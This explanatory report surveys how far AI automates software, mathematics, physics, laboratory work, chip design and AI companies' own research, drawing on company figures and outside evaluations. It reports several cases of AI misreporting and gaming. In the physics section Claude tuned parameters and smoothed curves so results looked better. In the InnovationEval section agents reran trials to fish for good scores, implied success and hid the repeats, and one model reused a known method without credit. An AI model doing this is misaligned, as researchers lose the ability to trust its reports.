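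Past studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so the bottleneck formula suggests that even instant coding would make them only about 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast. If coding took about a quarter of their time and AI made it eight times as fast, they would finish about 30% more work, which matches the GitHub result. The match may be a coincidence, though, because agents can write long-winded code, so eight times as many lines may not be eight times as much useful programming.

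Automatic tests can check whether code runs, but people still have to check whether it is safe and does what users need. In SWE-chat, a collection of session records that developers volunteered to share, only 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the changes that developers saved. Changes made by "vibe coding" introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes that people wrote alone. These developers may not be typical. Supervising agents is also hard work, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that it leaves Simon Willison, a prominent developer, mentally exhausted by 11am.

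Software employment hasn't fallen in proportion to the share of code that AI writes. Federal Reserve economists estimate that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Their method misses self-employed engineers, so the true slowdown may be smaller.

Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none reported AI as a factor. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices. Some companies may prefer not to admit AI's role, but research also suggests that AI mostly reduces hiring, which these notices don't record.

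Young engineers seem to be the most affected. In a blog post, Vivek Haldar contrasts rising job advertisements with a study in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 16% relative to the least exposed. This is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because total employment can stay stable while junior jobs fall sharply. The finding is still compatible with their account, since junior engineers do more of the routine coding in the middle layer.

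Companies may also stop hiring before AI can do the work. One manager told Stinebrickner-Kauffman in 2025 that AI wasn't yet making the team more productive, but that the company's executives expected it to do entry-level work within a year. A coding school reported that the job market was just as weak in industries that banned AI tools, such as finance, which suggests that other causes matter too. IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that large technology companies now hire 25% fewer people than in 2019, but only 11% fewer engineers.

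Narayanan and Kapoor predict that better models won't remove the need for engineers. They argue that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to make that decision equally well, so people move on to harder decisions. They also argue that demand for software grows as it gets cheaper, whereas mechanised farming could increase demand for food only so far because people can eat only so much. And societies can choose to keep people legally responsible for the software they release.

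These are good reasons to expect software jobs to last, but they don't show that there is any decision AI could never make. In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor also relied partly on agents being too unreliable to ship important code without human checks, and that may change. If agents become reliable enough, software could still keep its engineers because customers and courts insist on them, even if output would barely fall without them. By Cotra's test the field would then be close to full automation, even though most of its jobs would remain.

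### Three results in mathematics

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a suitable square grid form slightly more than *n* such pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum is *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The model found a family of arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. If δ were 0.01, an arrangement of 10^200 points would have at least 100 times as many pairs as points.

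The model found the argument, and OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check it. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, then published a shorter and slightly more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). They trace its crucial ideas to earlier human work. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agrees that the model used no fundamentally new tools, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, thinks AI's advantage is that it can follow long and risky lines of argument without being overwhelmed.

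Another of the nine, Timothy Gowers, wrote that a model lacking some essential mathematical ability could find a counterexample more easily than a proof. But he thought it would be hard to show that AI lacked any ability that mathematicians have.

A second AI system later reached much the same argument. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. They worked through 15 rounds, carrying forward partial results and failed attempts, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. This suggests that OpenAI's result didn't depend on one secret model. However, the system's developers chose a problem they knew AI could solve, which is easier than finding a solvable one among the thousands that remain open.

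The Riemann hypothesis, a much more important problem, dates from 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

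The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of autonomy than its fame suggests. Unlike other recent AI results, it apparently needed the expertise of the person guiding it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Alpöge chose where to look, starting with an easier version of the mathematics and later moving to one in which he thought he could combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

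An algorithm from theoretical computer science falls somewhere in between. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time was proportional to the size of the network times the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any network that anyone could build. They also had a linear-time method, whose running time was proportional to the size of the network alone, but it relied on random choices. For decades, no one knew whether a linear-time method could work without randomness.

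*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, showed on 23 November that a deterministic algorithm can find a minimum spanning tree in linear time. Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual help from people. They then verified, simplified and clarified the argument. The practical gain is tiny, but the problem was hard enough that Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

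Mathematics isn't the AI developers' own field, so these results seem to favour the explanation based on the nature of the work. But AI companies also put a lot of effort into mathematics, so the results can't show whether the nature of the work or the developers' effort matters more.

### How proof checkers save time

Lean has existed for years, but people used to have to translate proofs into it by hand. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for volunteers to check one of his complicated proofs. Johan Commelin, who wanted to take part, thought it could take a year or more (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The volunteers confirmed the central result in Lean the following summer. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes 2021 as a big year for Lean, partly because of this project.

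Alpöge's proof was already in Lean, so mathematicians could check it in one day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement and not a similar one.
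4. Several separately written programs confirmed every step of the exported proof.

According to Torres, written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish and would surely miss some mistakes.

Proof checkers can contain mistakes. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in them, including Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has seen no AI agent try this unless asked to. He nevertheless built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false result, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof.

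Checking a proof in Lean is also becoming routine. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, with Lean code, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP problem. Aaronson considers Lean verification a much stricter standard than journals normally require. A certified theorem can be used in other proofs immediately, so the speed of checking affects the whole field.

People haven't been able to understand the results as quickly as AI has produced them. Alpöge released a short outline of the Riemann proof, but one expert told Quanta Magazine that "it reads like it was written by an insane person". *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 major results in OpenAI's October release, while Williams counted 706 significant ones. Only some came with Lean certificates, and a day later it seemed that nobody had understood more than a few of the proofs. One proof settled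 the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz had worked towards proving for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra what one part of the argument claimed, it had to combine statements from all over the paper.

This is a bottleneck if the aim of mathematics is human understanding, which Musslick and colleagues consider one of the purposes of basic science. In that case, mathematicians have years of work to do on existing results. If the aim is only to produce true theorems, the field can continue at full speed without anyone understanding them.

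### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists also work mostly with equations and computers, but they have to choose approximations, and a proof checker can't determine whether an approximation is good. In December 2025 the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz tested how far Claude Opus 4.5 could get with a person checking its work instead. He limited himself to text instructions and didn't edit any files.

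Schwartz chose a problem of the kind he would give a second-year graduate student. The methods were established, the goal was clear, and he was confident he could do the calculation himself. The problem concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. At one point in its distribution, the standard approximations fail and the theory gives nonsensical predictions, which Claude had to correct.

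Schwartz first asked several leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, but all failed. He then had three models draw up a plan, which Claude divided into 102 tasks. Claude kept a file of notes on each task so it could look up earlier results. Within three days it had written a 20-page draft with convincing equations and graphs.

The draft was full of problems. Claude had adjusted parameters to make graphs match. In a later draft, it removed a source of uncertainty that looked too large and smoothed a curve to make it look nicer. The formula on which everything else depended was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to find this mistake, but Claude could fix it after a short instruction. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some errors, but in a few cases all three models missed terms.

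After two weeks and more than 110 drafts, Schwartz had a paper with a new theorem and predictions that experiments can test. He estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months alone, which implies that he worked about 6 to 11 times faster with the model. This is one person's guess about one project, and the project he picked suited the model.

Models have improved a lot since then. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had experts review six physics benchmarks and found that most of the supposed model errors they checked came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. It also solved 94.4% of 54 harder research-style challenges in at least one of four attempts.

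These were all well-posed problems with checkable answers. To do research, a physicist also has to find a problem worth solving and recognise which of four attempts is right. Schwartz thinks models have plenty of creativity but lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are promising. He advises students to consider experimental physics, where much of the work involves tasks like tightening a part by feel inside a cramped vacuum chamber.

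### Laboratory science

A robot was testing its own hypotheses more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King, Rowland and colleagues described Adam, a "robot scientist" that hypothesized which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and tested these hypotheses by growing different strains. Adam could start more than a thousand growth experiments a day, but it needed a technician to supply materials and remove waste. King's team confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments.

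Later robots could handle more kinds of equipment. The machine in *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) moved around a laboratory and used instruments designed for people. In eight days it ran 688 experiments, or 86 a day, and found mixtures six times better at using light to produce hydrogen than the ones it started with. Adam ran many more experiments a day, but they only involved growing yeast, so experiments per day is a poor way to compare laboratories.

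An automated laboratory can also run smoothly but misread its results. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that their A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software used X-ray measurements to identify the products. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the materials was new, because the software had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known. Materials science has no way to settle such a dispute as quickly as Lean can in mathematics.

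In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025), Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues used an automated laboratory to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light, in a stream of liquid. Most such laboratories wait for one reaction to finish before measuring it and starting the next. This one continuously changed and measured the mixture as it flowed, producing at least ten times as much data in the same time with fewer chemicals. The method relies on reactions that take place in liquid and can be measured as they happen, so it wouldn't help much with a powder that has to spend hours in a furnace.

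The other system used a general-purpose model. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 received the results of each round and designed the next. The six rounds included about 36,000 reactions. The cost fell from the previous best of $698 per gram to $422, a reduction of about 40%.

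This is close to end-to-end automation of one optimisation problem, but people chose the goal, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and helped improve the laboratory's procedures. The main results came from one protein, and the recipe might work less well for others. The loop stops whenever a project needs a machine the laboratory doesn't have, a measurement that software can't interpret reliably, or a new goal.

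### Chip design and civil engineering

Engineers can do almost all of chip design on a computer, so it should resemble software more than chemistry. AI companies also have an unusual reason to care about it, because they need better chips to train better models.

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a model by reinforcement learning to arrange the large components of a chip. The reward depended on estimates of wire length and crowding, which a computer can calculate before the chip is built. In under six hours, the model produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months, and Google used it for its AI chips.

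Cheng, Kahng and colleagues disputed this in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which found that older methods often did better than Google's. Google's researchers replied that the comparison had skipped an important stage of training and used far less computing power. The argument has been hard to settle because companies keep their chip designs secret, so even a field with clear scores can lack a check that everyone accepts.

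AI has since taken on other parts of chip design. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and that engineers had confirmed that the simpler version still worked. In 2026 the startup Verkor described an agent that turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. The agent designed the processor for a simulated manufacturing process used in research, so no factory could make it without changes to the design.

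The remaining problem is that mistakes are expensive. A programmer can fix a bug with an update, but a chip company may have to manufacture the chip again, which takes months and can cost millions of dollars. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects got a working chip on the first try. Engineers therefore spend much of their time looking for errors before manufacture. AI can help find them, but a company has good reason to keep people involved until an AI system has a long record of working chips.

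Civil engineering is slower still to automate, even though much of its design work is digital. A program can calculate the forces on a bridge in seconds, but it can't confirm that the ground matches the survey, that the builders followed the plan, or that the steel will last 80 years. Each site is different, so designers can't build the same bridge a thousand times and learn from the failures. Simulations can replace some of this experience, but only for problems their programmers anticipated.

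The law also requires a person to take responsibility. In the United States, a licensed engineer generally has to approve the plans for a public structure, and local officials check them against building codes. An AI system can draft the plans and do the calculations, but it can't hold a licence or pay damages. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability laws and regulation already limit how quickly AI can change many professions. Civil engineering is a clearer case than software because engineers needed a licence to approve structures long before AI. Better models won't remove this requirement on their own, but they could reduce the number of engineers working under each one who signs.

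### The missing failures

Published work makes AI look more reliable than it is, because people rarely publish attempts that failed. Schwartz deliberately chose a safe problem for his well-known paper, and he says that most of the ambitious ones he has tried with AI since then have failed. He also criticises "AI scientist" systems whose developers run hundreds or thousands of trials and call the best one interesting.

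Unreported failures matter less in mathematics than in laboratory work. Suppose AI succeeds once in 100 attempts. If each attempt costs $100 of computing and Lean can identify the one that worked, a new theorem costs $10,000, which is cheap for an important result. If each attempt is a $100,000 laboratory project, a success costs $10 million. A success rate that could transform mathematics could be useless in biology, so a list of successes is especially misleading for fields with expensive experiments.

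| Field | What AI has done | What people contributed | How they checked it | What remains human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Written much of the new code at some companies | Goals, supervision and corrections | Automatic tests and human review | Deciding what to build and answering for failures |
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Solved famous open problems | From a single prompt to months of expert guidance | Lean or expert readers | Choosing many of the problems and understanding the proofs |
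| Theoretical physics | Done the calculations for a research paper | A suitable problem and constant correction | An expert checked each step, with help from other models | Judging which problems and approximations are good |
| Laboratory science | Designed and run thousands of similar experiments | The goal, equipment and materials | Measurements, sometimes repeated by hand | New procedures, repairs and disputed results |
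| Chip design | Arranged components and simplified circuits | Specifications and final approval | Simulation, then a manufactured chip | Responsibility for expensive mistakes |
| Civil engineering | Helped with calculations and drafts | Site surveys, design choices and construction | Simulation, inspection and building codes | Legal approval and work on site |

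## How far AI companies have automated their own research

AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's researchers use AI agents every day, but people at both companies still decide what to research. Both companies published internal figures in 2026 that fill part of the biggest gap in the usage records, which mostly leave out the staff who build the leading models. The figures cover only AI research, so they are better evidence about which parts of AI research are automated first than about whether it is ahead of other fields.

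### Which parts of AI research AI does first

The task list that Epoch AI published in June 2026 makes it easier to see which work AI has taken over. Its six categories are:

- decide: choosing projects, dropping them and dividing up resources;
- design: research ideas and technical plans;
- build: code and datasets;
- run: training and testing models, looking after hardware and serving users;
- analyse: making sense of experiments, models and outside research;
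- communicate: findings, feedback and decisions.

Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It went into the most detail on tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it hardly needs people. At 1, AI helps with looking things up or polishing text, but the work stays the same. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction, and a person puts them together. The ratings are Epoch AI's own subjective judgements. An average of them would be hard to interpret because AI agents might not need to do every task that human teams do. For example, they might share results without writing memos.

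OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the text that its researchers' coding agents produced between January and August into the six categories. All six grew. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have since grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a tiny share. This suggests that agents took on coding first, then keeping experiments going, and have hardly started on planning. But a plan may be much shorter than a program, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it.

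Other evidence from OpenAI supports the same order. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post less often in one of the main channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they now ask those questions. They would probably have kept asking colleagues if the agents' answers weren't useful. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. The AI Security Institute's account from November describes much the same division of work.

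### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. For the first measure, Anthropic grades work by how much of it AI does. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the company's concern that AI could move from a stage where it "collaborates" to one where it "leads" and makes more of the important decisions. Epoch AI uses the same two words for levels 3 and 4 of its scale.

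In the five months to August, the share of Anthropic's research work at level 4, where people supervise only at a high level, rose from 1% to 26%. None of the work was at level 5, where AI works with almost no human involvement.

The zero is hard to interpret because the line between levels 4 and 5 depends partly on a company's rules. If a person has to approve every result, the work stays at level 4 even if that person almost never changes anything. Moving to level 5 could therefore require a decision by managers as well as a better model. Cotra's test is how much output would fall if the people left, which a count of supervised work doesn't measure.

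The rise to 26% could also exaggerate how much work people have given up, because some of the work that AI leads is new. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work wouldn't otherwise have happened, so it raised AI's share without relieving anyone of a task. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, makes a similar point about code. It argues that even people who worked much faster would write less code by hand than people produce with AI, because they would have better uses for their time.

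The same problem affects Anthropic's best-known figure. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. But the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Most of what Claude writes is therefore code that nobody would have written two years earlier.

### How often agents succeed

Anthropic grades its coding sessions with another copy of Claude, which counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these problems, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging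 option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

OpenAI also uses an AI system to grade sessions, but reports success rates only for tasks whose outcome it can establish. Agents became more successful between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. OpenAI counts these as successes, whereas Anthropic would exclude any session that needed a correction, so the two companies' success rates aren't comparable.

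Both methods are biased by how staff choose which tasks to give agents, and this bias is hard to remove. A higher success rate could mean that agents have improved or that staff have learned which tasks to avoid giving them. Staff who trust their agents more may also give them harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement.

OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day a person worked. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than the staff. But agent time is a poor measure of output because several agents may work on the same problem and all fail.

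The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Even the median comes to more than $150,000 over 250 working days, so OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth a lot. Use also grew faster among researchers than in other teams. Since everyone at the company presumably has access to similar tools, that fits the argument that AI developers automate their own work first. But researchers also write more code than most other staff, which would make agents more useful to them anyway.

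### Choosing what to try next

Claude is much better at reaching a fixed goal than at choosing one. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the original code was and that real training runs wouldn't speed up nearly as much. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the size of the speedup.

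Anthropic tested models' judgement with records of its researchers' work. It found 129 moments when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the session up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

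These moments favour the model because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher had made a poor choice. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If those rates hold more widely, Mythos Preview would beat researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of the researchers' choices were poor. Researchers at a leading company presumably do better than that. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell when to ignore it.

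Agents have also done whole projects within limits that people set. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, and the agents proposed and ran every experiment. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. In Epoch AI's terms, the agents handled most of the design, building, running and analysis, while people kept the most important decisions.

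### How much faster research has become

Estimates of AI's effect get smaller as they get closer to measuring research progress. Code per engineer has risen eightfold, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because earlier research found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

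In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing, and because it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

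By August, Anthropic was more cautious about the company as a whole. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its AI research, but had not yet doubled its speed. This is compatible with staff producing four times as much on their own projects, because four times as many experiments won't produce four times as much progress if many are less important or have to wait for computers.

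METR then made its own estimate, with access from August to October 2026 to Anthropic's internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by Globaia, an educational website, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, which mostly assisted people instead of working autonomously. By that estimate, the speedup from AI alone would be about 1.7 to 1.8 times, close to what Anthropic had said in August.

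| What the estimate measures | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer since 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic's records |
| Output on one's own projects | About 4 times | Anthropic's staff, March |
| Speed of the company's AI research | Less than 2 times | Anthropic, August |
| Pace of model improvement from all causes | About 2 times | METR, October |

Progress lags behind code output partly because some of the code has little value. Redwood Research published a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

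Thomas Kwa of METR argues, in an analysis that some colleagues disagree with, that faster coding can raise the amount of code only so far if other work doesn't also speed up. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needed as much planning and checking as before, they could produce only twice as much code even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise would therefore mean either that AI has also sped up planning and checking, or that each piece of code now gets less of both. Faster planning and checking would be a real gain in research speed, but doing less of them might only produce more code.

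The 26% figure also fits a modest speed-up. If AI took over 26% of the work people used to do and supervising it took no time, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. The rest of the gain would have to come from tasks that people and AI do together. This is a rough check, since some of the 26% is new work.

### Delegation, automation and progress

Arvind Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of AI's growing share by arguing that delegating tasks is different from automating the research process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. A company could delegate nearly every task on Epoch AI's list and still depend on a few people to decide which tasks to do and whether to believe the results. It could also automate the process and still be slowed by something else.

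Both companies describe new bottlenecks. Anthropic's staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so Claude now checks every change too. The company estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service, so people still need to look for bugs. Ideas are also easier to produce, and staff now have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue, which makes it harder to choose among them.

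OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran a record number per person in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. When OpenAI restricted work on its newest model for security reasons that month, increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop in computing, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in code and experiments would suggest.

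Jack Clark concluded in May 2026 that AI agents can now do most of the methodical engineering behind AI progress. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028, someone will more likely than not be able to ask an AI system to "make a better version of yourself" and have it do so entirely on its own.

In their report for Anthropic, Clark and Marina Favaro respond to the objection that the work still left to humans matters most. They argue that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and that methodical engineering accounts for most of the progress in between. Even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, they argue, each person could direct far more work than before. They also think that choosing good directions may be an ordinary skill that models are bad at for a while and then learn, as happened with explaining jokes.

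Clark and Favaro estimate that setting directions makes up less than a tenth of the work. If it took 5% of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, research could go 20 times faster under the bottleneck formula. METR's estimate for October was about 2 times. The gap is consistent with their argument, because people still do or supervise much of the other 95%, and agents take time to do their part. But it makes the share of work AI could do a poor guide to current progress. Narayanan's distinction describes 2026 better, while Clark's forecast depends on whether AI can also take over the decisions and the checking. The rise from 51% to 64% in the test of next steps is some evidence that it can, but the 20% result shows that it is still a long way from doing so.

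### What outsiders can check

Only the companies have the records behind most of these figures. High figures help them attract investors and support calls for government action. Wheatley notes that Anthropic published its measures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading companies to coordinate a slowdown. In a risk report, however, a company may prefer lower figures, because a large acceleration would be a reason for stricter precautions. Anthropic's published estimates therefore need to be compared with each other as well as with outside evidence.

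Outside reviewers can ask questions that the company didn't choose, but they may not be able to publish the answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to say when its findings depended on redacted material. METR reports that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled how much AI R&D at Anthropic had sped up.

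Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could check the sample behind the 26%, regrade some sessions by hand and find out how often supervisors change what an agent has done. Using the same method at OpenAI would make the two companies' figures comparable for the first time. Computing power may be the easiest thing to verify, because chips leave more physical evidence than decisions. Evaluators would also have to measure AI-led work in chemistry and mathematics to learn whether AI research is ahead of those fields in automation.

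## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

At an AI company, skilled staff choose which tasks to give to agents and step in when something goes wrong. A controlled test removes most of this help. The evaluators fix the task, the budget and the standard in advance, so they count failures as well as successes. Agents have done very well in tests that reward tuning and combining known methods, but badly when they had to invent a method or judge their own work.

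### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can match a discovery that people have already made but that the model has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report the first results. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The test had four steps:

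1. Epoch AI gave the agent some starting code and an existing training method that already worked well.
2. It asked for a new post-training technique that would score better. Post-training is the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from large amounts of text.
3. The agent came up with ideas, programmed them, ran experiments and analysed the results until it succeeded or gave up. It had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for 125 days, and no internet access.
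4. The researchers compared the agent's improvement with SDPO's.

Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came close. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar running times and counted only the permitted parts of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

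Both agents nevertheless implied that they had succeeded. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good because results vary by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best score from ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts show that both agents recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own repeats out. A researcher who delegated a project to either agent would have to check every result, which could use up much of the time saved.

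By the time Epoch AI finished its analysis, newer models were available that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. The test could show whether these models could implement a known idea, but no longer whether they could invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and dropped it after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the paper's result, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. Agents that can finish a day's engineering may still fail to get a difficult method working over a whole project.

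SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success. Human researchers who use 3,000 GPU-hours on an idea that fails rarely write a paper about it, so nobody knows how often a person would do as well, and a score of 15% doesn't mean AI is 15% as good as a typical researcher. The result also comes from a single paper, and other discoveries might be easier to match.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Epoch AI had published no InnovationEval results for either by early December 2026. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand the test. To measure invention in the newest models, it will need a discovery that isn't in their training data.

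### Automating the work at Epoch AI

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI models to do three pieces of Epoch's work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, about as much effort as he would normally make, and the models failed at all three.

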